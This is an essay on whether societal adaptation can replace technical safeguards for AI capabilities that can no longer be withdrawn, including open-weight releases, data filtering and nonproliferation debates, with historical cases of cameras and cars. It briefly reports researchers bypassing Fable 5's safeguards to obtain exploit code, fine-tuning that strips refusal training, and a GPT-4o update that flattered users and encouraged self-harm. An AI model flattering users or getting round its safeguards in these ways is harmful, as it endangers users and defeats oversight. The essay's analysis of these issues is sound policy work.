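# Can societal adaptation replace technical safeguards for AI capabilities that cannot be withdrawn?

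## When can an AI capability no longer be withdrawn?

Societal adaptation to artificial intelligence (AI) means changing something other than the AI, such as a law, a habit or a bank's procedures, so that a given AI capability does less harm. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines it as reducing the expected negative impacts of a capability while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how far they have spread, usually called their diffusion. The main alternative is the technical safeguard, which limits what an AI model will do or who can use it. For example, a developer may train a model to refuse certain requests, put a filter in front of it, or admit only vetted customers. The paper says that most work on the risks of more advanced systems has gone into such safeguards.

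Many safeguards work only if somebody still controls the model, and for some capabilities nobody does. For example, software that makes realistic fake pictures of a real person is on private computers in many countries, and no developer or government can recall it. How much society must then rely on adaptation depends on how complete the loss of control is, which varies more than the word "irreversible" suggests.

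### Weights, hosted access and open release

A present-day AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text, images or other output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a computer powerful enough to run them can use the model. Control over a model therefore depends largely on where the copies are.

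The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) places models on a scale of access. The image generator Midjourney is near the closed end, since the public can use it only through the company's own application. Claude 4 was available through an interface that accepted requests from other people's software, and GPT-5 also let customers adjust the model for their own needs. In all these cases the weights stay with the company or its cloud provider. Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 are in the open half of the scale, because their developers put the weights online for anyone to download. Such models are "open-weight", but most are not "open source", because their developers withhold the training data and code.

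A developer can withdraw a model that people use only through its servers. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published. People download it more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. If it had shown the same faults, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to use it, but every existing copy would have kept working as before.

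A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer recall the model or see what people do with it, so it cannot notice a pattern of abuse or close an abuser's account. It also loses the power to label the output. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a hosting company can watermark every image it generates, but a person running the model at home can leave the watermark out. Their framework is more credible on this point because one of the two organisations behind it, Z.AI, is a Chinese developer that publishes open models itself. Microsoft (2026), in a letter defending open weights, also concedes that the original developer cannot control weights once they are released. People who disagree about whether the benefits of open release are worth it still agree that it cannot be undone.

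### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

An AI capability can still be withdrawn when its developer can switch the model off for every user, as Anthropic did in June 2026. On 9 June the American company released one underlying model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The order gave no details of the concern behind it, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched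 both models off for everyone.

The cause turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. In late June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a selected group, which Fortune (2026) put at over 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier works against the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests than before.

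Every step in this story depended on Anthropic's control of the weights, but the suspension may not have withdrawn the capability that had worried the government. Anthropic repeated the exploit demonstration on eight other models, including several of its own older ones and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce it. Anthropic had an interest in finding this. If the finding is right, the order withdrew a model but left that capability about as available as before. Only the capabilities unique to the new model were unavailable during those weeks.

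The day after the order, Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download and run on their own hardware. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the release as the market's reply. A government could order Z.ai to stop distributing the model, but Z.ai cannot turn off copies that people have already downloaded.

Published image generators have been in the same position for longer. Casper and colleagues report that modified versions of open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic sexual abuse images of children. An order against the original developer might close its download page, but it would not remove copies on private disks or the modified versions that other people have made and shared.

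### Four routes out of control

The clearest way for a capability to become impossible to withdraw is deliberate open release, but a developer can also lose the weights against its will. Meta first offered its Llama model only to researchers who applied for it, and within a week someone with access, rather than an intruder, had leaked it online. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. To outsiders, a stolen model would look much like a published one, except that its new holders would have no reputation or legal standing to protect.

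Falling training costs can also make a capability impossible to withdraw, even if no model is released or stolen. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which took an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing to train. Two years later, the company Mosaic was advertising the same performance for about a tenth of that. The figure is a seller's claim, but costs had clearly fallen. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 had. A government that had restricted access to GPT-3's weights in 2020 would by then have had to control dozens of other models too.

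Published knowledge helps lower the cost. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that commercial developers often adopt techniques from open models, and that advances in closed systems often inform open research. So even if a company keeps its weights fully secure, others may still learn part of what it knows about building them. The same update estimates that open models lag the leading closed ones by less than a year.

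These routes differ in how they could be blocked. A release is a decision that a law can forbid, and better security can prevent a leak. Cheaper training and shared methods come from many people's ordinary research and engineering, most of it unrelated to the harmful use, so there is no single act to prohibit.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two policy targets that training costs affect differently. The cost of building the best model rises every year, while the cost of matching any given level of performance falls steeply once somebody has reached it. A frontier target concerns whichever systems are the most advanced at the time. Only a few organisations can build those, in computing centres too large to hide, and controls on chip exports may have some effect on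 them. A fixed-capability target concerns a specific ability, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid, which the policy aims to keep from people who would misuse it, however old the technology becomes.

Toner objects to the goal of holding a fixed AI capability back indefinitely, though she does not conclude that delay is useless. She imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could begin by watching the large stockpiles and enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become more intrusive and less effective. With AI, she writes, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

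Some capabilities become cheap sooner than others. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open models still take substantial computing power and expertise to run and alter, which for now concentrates their misuse among well-resourced groups. Fake photographs are at the opposite extreme, because they only have to be good enough to pass as real. Once home computers can produce them, further progress at the frontier makes little difference to whether the capability can be withdrawn. On Toner's distinction, then, the question of withdrawal is mainly about a level of performance and only secondarily about a named product. A regulator may withdraw a product without withdrawing the capability, as perhaps happened in June 2026.

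### Which safeguards survive release

Filters and monitors are programs separate from the model, so anyone who runs the weights privately can disable them. A lasting safeguard has to be in the weights themselves, and the test of it is how much further training, or fine-tuning, it takes to undo.

A small amount of further training, called fine-tuning, can undo protections that developers add to a finished model. These include training the model to refuse requests, and "unlearning", which tries to erase a field of knowledge the model has already learned. Casper and colleagues found that inventors of such defences often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more, but that the best result to hold up when other teams tested it was resistance to around several hundred fine-tuning steps, each a small update to the model's weights.

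Developers do better to keep dangerous material out of training than to add defences afterwards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes language models of 6.9 billion parameters trained from scratch without documents that touched on biological threats. The stricter version of the filter removed about 8% of the main training collection. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of retraining on the missing subject (a token is a word or piece of a word), over ten times what the added-on defences withstood. However, the filtered models could still use published knowledge when the researchers supplied the relevant text along with a question, as a search tool might. No defence the team tried held up against retraining and supplied text together.

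Later work has refined data filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. At 1.8 billion parameters, recovering the missing knowledge took 13 times as much retraining as it did after a standard unlearning technique. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further. It used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous field and, every fifty steps throughout training, ran a step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. At about one billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to bring the model level with an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage was only threefold in the smallest model tested, so it appears to grow with model size.

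Even after the twentyfold gain, the figure is only two million tokens, which is perhaps the length of twenty books and about one ten-thousandth of the text on which the model had trained. (This figure is not comparable with the 300 million tokens of *Deep Ignorance*, which used questions to test a larger model's knowledge of biology, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured how well their model predicted medical papers.) Casper and colleagues doubt whether even resistance to thousands of steps is a meaningful barrier, since the retraining may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Attackers might still find it hard to get the right training material, but nobody yet knows how much that would delay them.

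Filtering also works better for some capabilities than for others. According to Casper and colleagues, it can remove knowledge of whole scientific fields but does little against general tendencies such as toxicity, and it is unclear whether it could separate offensive hacking from defensive hacking. Image generators may be a more hopeful case. Bengio and colleagues link the misuse of these models for fake intimate pictures to the nude images in their training data, which developers can leave out, but only before release. This research comes too late for generators already in circulation, and people who have kept an unsafe model can continue to use it after a safer one is released.

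### Withdrawal by degrees

A capability that still exists can become harder to reach. Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub can remove a model from their pages. Bengio and colleagues judge this a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though not to a motivated person who finds a copy elsewhere. Hugging Face also struggles, according to Casper and colleagues, to identify models that break its rules among the very large number it hosts.

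Opinions differ on how far governments should press such intermediaries. An article in Tech Policy Press argues for a ban on open models that fail a safety review. It quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users. The article compares this to the argument that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding. Peng is surely right about a determined attacker abroad, but many people who misuse an image generator have never handled model weights and would not know how to. They use a finished website or app, which needs a host, usually a place in an app store or search engine, and a way to take payment. Any business that provides one of these can refuse to serve it. Such refusals will not prevent a harm that requires only one skilled and patient person, but they might prevent much of a harm that is common mainly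 because it is easy, even with the weights still in circulation.

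## How is adaptation supposed to reduce harm?

When a payment company refuses to serve a website for fake nude pictures, the AI model behind the site remains as capable and as easy to download as before, so the refusal counts as adaptation under Bernardi and colleagues' definition. Their framework shows where such measures act and, with a little arithmetic, how much they would have to achieve to make up for a missing safeguard.

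### From a capability to its damage

The framework describes a chain of five steps. Somebody develops an AI capability, the capability diffuses, a user applies it in a way that could cause harm, the use leads to an initial harm, and that harm leads to a wider impact, such as a loss of money, lives or national security.

The paper's running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive message tailored to one person to get into a company's systems. Sending the message is the use. The initial harm occurs if the criminal gets sensitive information. Suppose the company makes weapons and the criminal sells its designs to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses. Any lives lost as a result are part of the impact. Bernardi and colleagues accept that analysts could divide the same case in several equally valid ways, and they advise choosing one use, harm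 or impact of interest and working out the other steps from there.

Adaptation acts on the use of AI capabilities and on the initial harm and impact that follow, whereas technical safeguards act earlier, on development and diffusion. The paper has a name for adaptation at each of its three stages.

Avoidance makes harmful use rarer by making it harder or less worthwhile. In the phishing case, the company can keep staff names and contact details away from criminals. Criminal penalties also count as avoidance because, although courts impose them after the harm, the threat of punishment influences people while they are deciding whether to act.

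Defence lowers the chance that the harmful use succeeds once someone attempts it. The company can train its staff to recognise phishing, install software that warns them of suspicious messages, and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files.

Remedy limits the damage that follows after the initial harm has occurred. The company might have kept some false documents on its servers, so that the buyer of the stolen files cannot rely on them. Bernardi's shorter essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* suggests insurance or compensation for ordinary people who lose money to phishing.

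The same scheme fits harms that have little to do with theft. Against fake media in an election, a government could make interference a crime (avoidance), news organisations could attach records of origin to genuine photographs (defence), and in an extreme case the authorities could rerun the vote (remedy). Malawi and Germany have both rerun elections because of irregularities unrelated to AI. Bernardi and colleagues offer these examples to help readers think about adaptation, and do not claim that the measures would work.

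### A formula and an invented example

The paper contains no calculation, but its three points of intervention match the three factors of a simple formula:

expected harm = harmful uses × chance that a use succeeds × loss per success

Avoidance lowers the number of uses, defence lowers the chance of success, and remedy lowers the loss. In an example with invented figures, criminals send 10,000 phishing messages, 2% of them succeed, and each success costs the victim $5,000. AI then makes messages so cheap to write that the criminals send ten times as many.

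| Situation | Messages | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 10,000 | 2% | $5,000 | $1m |
| With AI, no adaptation | 100,000 | 2% | $5,000 | $10m |
| With better defence | 100,000 | 0.5% | $5,000 | $2.5m |
| With better defence and 40% of losses recovered | 100,000 | 0.5% | $3,000 | $1.5m |

Adaptation has prevented 85% of the harm that would otherwise have occurred, but people still lose 50% more than they did before. To bring the harm back down to $1m, banks would have to recover 60% of the losses instead of 40%. If the number of messages grew another tenfold and nothing else changed, the harm would be $15m. As long as misuse keeps growing, adaptation therefore has to keep improving to stop harm from rising.

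Because the factors multiply, a safeguard is still worth having alongside good adaptation. If it stopped half of the 100,000 messages, the harm would fall from $1.5m to $750,000. To replace that safeguard, adaptation would have to make defence and remedy twice as effective.

Real cases are more complicated than the formula. AI may make each message more convincing as well as cheaper, which would raise the success rate along with the number of messages. Criminals also react to defences. When fewer messages succeed, some criminals may give up, but if an extra message costs almost nothing, others may send four times as many and find as many victims as before.

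Compensating a victim does not always reduce the total loss. If a bank freezes a transfer and returns the money, the loss shrinks, but if an insurer pays the victim, the thief still has the money and the insurer's other customers bear the cost. Bernardi and colleagues count compensation as a remedy because it spreads the cost, which helps when the loss would have ruined one household but does not reduce the sum stolen. The 40% in the example therefore has to be money taken back from thieves.

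Finally, the formula uses average losses, so it gives the same total for a thousand thefts of $1,000 as for a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1bn. A society could absorb the thefts far more easily than the $1bn loss. The formula also assumes that losses can be measured in money, which is doubtful for a death or a child's humiliation.

### Norms, feelings and institutions on the chain

Norm change can affect all three factors. If teenagers come to despise anyone who makes a fake nude of a classmate, fewer of them may do it. If voters stop taking a photograph as proof, a fake picture of a politician accepting a bribe will deceive fewer of them. And if employers learn to disregard fake pictures, the people shown in them have less to lose.

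Desensitization, the weakening of an emotional response after repeated exposure, could lower only the loss per success, and only where part of that loss is shock or distress. A viewer who has seen many fakes may be less disturbed by the next one, but getting used to fraud does not restore a pensioner's savings. Onlookers may also grow indifferent to a fake image that still distresses the person it depicts. If they then stop reporting harmful uses or pressing for punishment, the number of such uses might even increase.

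Institutional adjustment means changes in laws, procedures and organisations. It can act at any point in the chain from harmful use to harm. A criminal law may deter the use, a bank's delay on large transfers may stop a fraud from succeeding, and a hospital's backup generator may keep patients alive after an attack on the power grid. Unlike a change in how people feel, institutional adjustment usually requires someone to decide on it and pay for it.

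### The cycle of assessment and response

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring the results, because the first attempt is unlikely to find the right measures. A bank facing AI-written phishing would first find out how criminals use the new tools and how often they succeed. It might then compare delaying large transfers with running a training campaign, considering both the expense and the inconvenience to honest customers. After introducing the delay, it would check whether losses had fallen, then extend, change or drop the measure. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep carrying out this cycle.

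Every step can go wrong. AI often contributes to harm indirectly, which makes assessment harder than it was for smoking, which causes harm through a simpler mechanism. Even with smoking, society took decades to act after people widely understood the danger. Some responses depend on technology that does not exist when the problem appears. For example, airbags did not exist when cars first became common. Other responses need governments to agree, or organisations to have the staff and money to act. New AI capabilities may also arrive faster than institutions can complete a round of the cycle.

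For that last reason, one of the paper's nine recommendations is that developers release their most advanced systems in stages, which gives society more time to adapt. Staged release is itself a safeguard because it limits who can use a model. So adaptation, as its main theorists describe it, relies partly on the kind of control it would have to replace.

### Resilience beside safeguards

In the resilience section of their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues divide the task by time instead of by causal step. A society can resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it and adapt to make the next one less damaging. For instance, organisations can resist cyberattacks by requiring a second proof of identity at login. They can absorb an attack by dividing their network into segments, so that infected machines can be isolated while the rest keep working. Offline backups let them recover without paying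 a ransom, and reporting incidents to a qualified body helps everyone adapt. Bengio and colleagues use "adaptation" for only the last of these four functions, whereas Bernardi and colleagues use it for measures of all four kinds.

Bengio and colleagues say that resilience complements technical safeguards. They treat it as a further layer of defence in depth, the engineering practice of using independent protections that back one another up. They argue that safeguards may fail in use and that some risks appear only when AI systems interact with other systems and institutions, beyond any developer's control. If they are right about these interactions, a society would need resilience even with perfect safeguards. They concede that there is still little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI.

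*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with contributions from more than 100 researchers and officials from 13 countries, takes a similar position. The previous year's edition covered assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them after deployment. The new edition adds societal resilience as a fourth part because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Open-weight models were a major reason for the change, since the contributors believe nobody can rely on prevention alone once weights are public.

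This too is a case for using adaptation alongside technical safeguards, since the same agenda asks for better data filtering, more durable removal of dangerous knowledge, and stricter testing before release. Its chapter on resilience also covers more than adaptation in the strict sense, because Casper and Mindermann include watermarks on AI output and the monitoring of customers by companies that host models. Bernardi and colleagues list a hosting company's watermarks, and its power to cut off abusive customers, among the interventions on diffusion. The difference matters because such measures do nothing about a copy of a model on a private computer. Any argument that "resilience" can replace safeguards therefore depends on how many of the measures it counts as resilience are themselves safeguards.

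### Moving the main defence away from the model

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come much closer to proposing adaptation as a replacement for technical safeguards. They argue that the main defences against misuse must lie downstream of the model, where attackers try to do damage, because a model often lacks the context that makes a request harmful. A phishing campaign, for example, may involve searching public profiles, picking out targets and writing persuasive emails. Each task is harmless by itself, and the attacker's own software combines them. A model that receives only the email request cannot distinguish marketing from fraud, so a developer cannot train it to refuse criminals without making it refuse honest users too.

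So they would put the effort into email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, operating systems that prevent unauthorised access, and training for users. Security engineers have spent decades improving these defences against human attackers, and these defences work regardless of who or what wrote the message. Against biological weapons, the equivalent is to screen orders for dangerous materials.

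The argument is convincing for phishing but weaker for requests whose purpose is obvious. Someone who asks an image generator to undress a classmate in a photograph has supplied most of the context, so a model that refuses will rarely block legitimate work.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that they are "not against model alignment", the training that makes a model behave as its developers intend. They would rely on it less but still keep it, because they credit it with reducing harmful and biased output and hindering casual attackers. They would have adaptation replace some other safeguards, such as removing dangerous knowledge from models and limiting fine-tuning. They class these as nonproliferation, their term for policies that restrict who can obtain powerful AI. They believe that such measures, with limited exceptions, make society less resilient and so increase the risk in the long run.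 If only a few companies may supply powerful models, a flaw in one model exposes everybody who depends on it, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows. Defenders would also lose tools that determined attackers could build for themselves.

They propose four groups of policies instead. The first protects things that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets. The second builds the ability to respond, for example by bringing technical experts into government and requiring developers to disclose more. The third includes early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and help for defenders who adopt AI. They expect all of these to be useful however AI develops. The fourth includes open release of models and more competition between developers, which they admit could make a far more powerful AI harder to control. They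 recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course.

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan responded to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" government action. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies that did not do the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They think a strict ban on the spread of AI capabilities would do all three and still not last, because AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium and one discovery that made training much cheaper could undo the ban.

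They accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and that limits on access to advanced systems might help in the short run. But they argue that a few months' delay achieves little if nobody uses it to prepare. They largely agree with Bernardi and colleagues on this, though their rhetoric is more hostile to control.

The essay also contains the best reason to doubt its own programme, which is that a government can restrict a handful of AI companies with a single order, whereas resilience requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals, schools and small firms to act more or less together. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the American federal government is bad at this and has done little so far, and they rightly conclude that it should improve. But if a society gave up its safeguards before its government improved, it would have neither form of protection in the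 meantime.

### The case for limiting the spread

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the priority for some capabilities must be to keep them away from terrorists and other dangerous groups. The three are, respectively, an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the AI company Scale AI. To decide which capabilities to restrict, they would ask whether a technology helps defenders or attackers more, and whether an attack could be catastrophic. They think a technology that favours defence should spread widely, but one that favours attack and could cause a catastrophe should not. They consider the decision debatable when a technology favours attackers but the harm stays local.

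The paper places biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure among the catastrophic cases where attackers have the advantage. A new pathogen can multiply and spread while researchers are still looking for a cure, and many viruses still have none. Operators of power and water systems may leave known software flaws unfixed for years, a problem called "patch lag", because the system cannot stop running or the firm that wrote the software has closed. The defender has to deal with every flaw because an attacker needs only one. The paper also cites the Strategic Defense Initiative, a 1980s American project to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, which never produced a reliable shield despite heavy spending.

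In terms of the formula, they doubt that defence can make the chance of success small enough or that remedy can reduce the loss much, which leaves limiting the number of uses. Even one use of a contagious pathogen may be too many, so that number has to stay at zero.

They propose to do this with three kinds of control:

- Governments would license the sale of advanced AI chips and keep track of where the chips are, partly through features that let a chip report its location.
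- Developers would protect their weights against terrorists and disloyal employees. The authors consider protection against the most capable states implausible, and too costly to attempt.
- Companies would keep refusal training, filters and identity checks on the models they host.

They also want an international agreement never to publish the weights of a model with the skill of an expert virologist.

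The two camps disagree less about the facts than their conclusions suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids have weak defences and will be at real risk. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can withstand attacks much better. Whether attackers keep their advantage over a power grid therefore depends largely on whether somebody pays to modernise it.

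Kapoor and Narayanan point out that someone planning a biological attack still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that society can obstruct access to all three. Hendrycks and colleagues are thinking mainly of what happens once a pathogen is spreading, when cures come too late. These claims can both be true, and together they imply that adaptation against pathogens has to reduce harm mainly by preventing attacks, with few defences left if prevention fails.

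By the paper's test, fake nude pictures would probably count as local harm, which would make the case for nonproliferation controls debatable, but the image generators are already beyond such controls. The argument for nonproliferation applies to the next dangerous capability, while somebody can still withhold it.

### Does planning to adapt weaken prevention?

A critic may accept that adaptation reduces harm but worry that talking about it might convince people that society will cope, so they stop insisting on safeguards. More capabilities would then spread, and the gain from adaptation would shrink or disappear. Economists call this kind of effect moral hazard. An insured person, for example, takes more risks because someone else will bear part of the loss.

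Climate policy has had the same argument for longer. There, "mitigation" means cutting emissions, and "adaptation" means living with the warming that occurs anyway, for example by building flood defences. Many environmentalists used to avoid discussing adaptation because they feared it would weaken support for cutting emissions. Talk of adaptation could do this by making climate change look manageable. But Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash (2018) point out in *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship* that it could also have the opposite effect, because people who learn what adaptation costs might become keener to cut emissions.

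*Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?* (Carrico, Truelove and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments on this question. In one, participants read a news article about an irrigation technology. Different versions presented the technology as a way to use water more efficiently, cut emissions, or protect against drought (a form of adaptation). Political moderates who read the drought version rated climate change as a higher priority than moderates who read the other versions, and gave more support to a subsidy for the technology. This pattern did not recur in the other experiment, so it is weak evidence that talk of adaptation helps. But neither experiment showed any sign that such talk reduced concern about climate change or support for cutting emissions.

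Later experiments have mostly had similar results. In 2014, 800 British adults read a short text about either adapting to climate change or cutting emissions. On average, the two groups were then equally willing to support emissions policies. This was a demanding test because the comparison text promoted emissions cuts directly. People who had worried little about the climate beforehand responded slightly better to the adaptation text, while those who had worried a great deal responded slightly better to the emissions text.

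Researchers have also studied whether people become complacent when they hear about geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight or remove carbon dioxide from the air. In an experiment with about 340,000 Facebook users, messages about geoengineering mostly did not change how willing people were to support a large environmental charity, even though it sounds more like a cure than a flood wall does. In at least one other experiment, however, learning about carbon dioxide removal lowered support for emissions policies.

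These findings make it unlikely that merely mentioning adaptation turns the public against prevention. They are less reassuring about AI developers and governments, because the participants only read a short text and then answered questions or clicked on a link, and few of them stood to gain from the answer. A developer that could save money or attract customers by dropping a safeguard has a stronger motive to do so, and could use "society will adapt" as a respectable excuse. Officials with a limited budget may face a similar temptation. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, that adaptation receives 27% of climate finance. This shows that the world can pay for both adaptation and emissions cuts at once, but not how much would have gone to cutting emissions if adaptation had never been an option.

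Trust in prevention could also create moral hazard. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that governments which trust in nonproliferation will neglect their other defences, and that the damage will be greater when nonproliferation fails. They offer no experimental evidence, but their reasoning is the same as in the insurance example. Which danger is greater probably depends on the capability. If copies are already on private computers everywhere, there is little prevention left to neglect, and false confidence in safeguards is the more likely mistake. But the promise that society will adapt could influence the decision to release a capability when its developer still holds the only copy.

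## How did societies adjust to earlier inventions they could not recall?

The expectation that society will adapt rests mostly on what happened with earlier inventions. Bernardi and colleagues write that new technologies bring new risks and that society typically adapts to them over time. Their examples are the rise and fall of smoking and of pedestrian road collisions in the United Kingdom. The car is a fair test because no government could have recalled it once millions of people owned one. The portable camera is also a fair test, and it is closer to an image generator because it let strangers make and spread pictures of people who had not agreed to it. Societies learned to live with both, but the adjustment took about fifteen years in one case and twenty in the other, and it left much of the original complaint unresolved.

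### The Kodak and New York's privacy law

Photography took training until 1888, when the American manufacturer George Eastman brought out the first Kodak. It cost $25 and came loaded with film for 100 pictures, according to Smithsonian magazine. The owner pressed a button for each picture, then posted the whole camera to the factory, where staff developed the film and put in a new roll. The magazine's *How the Rise of the Camera Launched a Fight* reports that the company had sold 1.2 million cameras by 1905 and nearly a third of Americans had taken up photography.

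The public soon came to resent strangers with cameras. In 1889 the New York Times, quoted by the History News Network, warned that a man might photograph a young woman off guard "just out of spite" if she refused to pose. *Camera fiends*, a post on the Kottke blog, reprints an account of a beach resort that put up a notice forbidding Kodaks. The wealthy Reginald Vanderbilt reportedly horsewhipped a man he accused of taking his picture without permission.

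Fake nudes of real people are as old as the Kodak camera. In 1888, the year it went on sale, the anti-obscenity campaigner Anthony Comstock arrested an amateur photographer for selling pictures he had made by hand, joining the heads of "innocent women" to other women's naked bodies.

Advertisers also bought genuine portraits from photographers without asking the sitters, because they wanted pictures of respectable women and commercial modelling did not yet exist. In 1904 a photographer in Iowa sold the negatives of a widow named Elizabeth Peck to a whiskey company. Newspapers across the country then ran advertisements that presented her as a nurse who recommended the whiskey to her patients, although she was not a nurse and did not drink.

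Two lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, had proposed a remedy in 1890. Their *Harvard Law Review* article, "The Right to Privacy", blamed "instantaneous photographs and newspaper enterprise" for invading private life. PetaPixel's *How the Kodak Brownie Changed Privacy Rights Forever* (2021) connects the article with the annoyance of an elite used to controlling its public image. Warren and Brandeis based their argument on a reinterpretation of older cases, including one in which Prince Albert had stopped a publisher from exhibiting private etchings that he and Queen Victoria had made. The English judges had spoken of property and breach of trust, but Warren and Brandeis thought such rulings really protected a person's right to be let alone.

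New York's highest court considered this theory in 1902, in *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co*. A flour company had put Abigail Roberson's face on about 25,000 advertising prints without her knowledge, and they hung in shops, warehouses and saloons. According to Chief Judge Alton Parker's (1902) summary of her complaint, people who recognised her jeered at her, and the shock confined her to bed under a doctor's care. She asked for $15,000 and an order to stop the prints. The court dismissed her claim by four votes to three.

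Parker mainly worried that courts would have no principle for limiting such a right. If judges could forbid a portrait on an advertisement, he reasoned, they would also have to forbid one in a newspaper, or one that "an impertinent individual with a camera" had taken in the street. Next they would have to forbid written descriptions of a person's looks or habits, and then a neighbour's spoken remarks. But a legislature could draw an arbitrary line, and he suggested that it ban the use of a person's name or picture in advertising without their consent.

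The ruling caused an outcry, as the lawyer Daniel Kornstein recounts in *Judicial Notice* (2006), and one of the judges in the majority took the rare step of defending it in a law journal. At its next session, in 1903, the New York legislature made it a crime to use a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent, and let the victim sue for damages and an injunction. In 1905 the Supreme Court of Georgia went further in *Pavesich*, which rejected the New York majority's reasoning and held, without relying on any statute, that using a person's picture in an advertisement without consent violated a right of privacy. Nearly every other state's courts eventually followed Georgia.

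This legal adaptation came fifteen years after the first Kodak and dealt with only a narrow part of the problem. The statute did not stop anyone from photographing a stranger on the beach or showing the picture to friends. When Parker ran for president in 1904, he complained that he could not put his hands in his pockets without fear of "some fellow with a camera". Roberson, then 21, wrote to remind him that, under his own court opinion, he had no right to prevent such photographs. The New York Times printed her letter on its front page.

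People adjusted by habit to whatever the statute did not cover. As more people took snapshots, being photographed became ordinary and felt less like a violation. People today seldom object to appearing in the background of a stranger's holiday picture, and someone who attacked the photographer would get little sympathy. It is hard to tell how much the harm itself fell, because a bather who no longer minds the camera loses little, while one who still minds but has stopped complaining is no better off than in 1889.

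The statute also was not much of a response to the Kodak itself. Roberson's picture was a studio portrait, which an advertiser could have misused before 1888, and the newer technology that hurt her was cheap printing. The law also had an unusually easy target, because an advertiser has to give its name to sell anything, while the man who photographed a woman out of spite left no name. The prints of Roberson carried the name of the flour company above that of the box company that made them, so she knew exactly whom to sue.

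In the meantime, the women in the pictures suffered the harm. Roberson received no compensation for her illness. Magazines advised their readers to be careful about who got hold of their negatives, according to the legal scholar Jessica Lake, whom Lakshmi Gandhi quotes in an article for the History Channel's website.

### Cars and jaywalking

Cars were far deadlier than cameras and changed habits more. In *Street Rivals*, the historian Peter Norton (2007) traces the argument over American city streets from 1909 to 1930. At the start of that period, most people thought of a street as a public place for anyone who did not endanger or obstruct others, including children at play. They saw fast cars as intruders. In 1906 the typical state speed limit in cities was ten miles an hour, and judges and juries usually sided with pedestrians.

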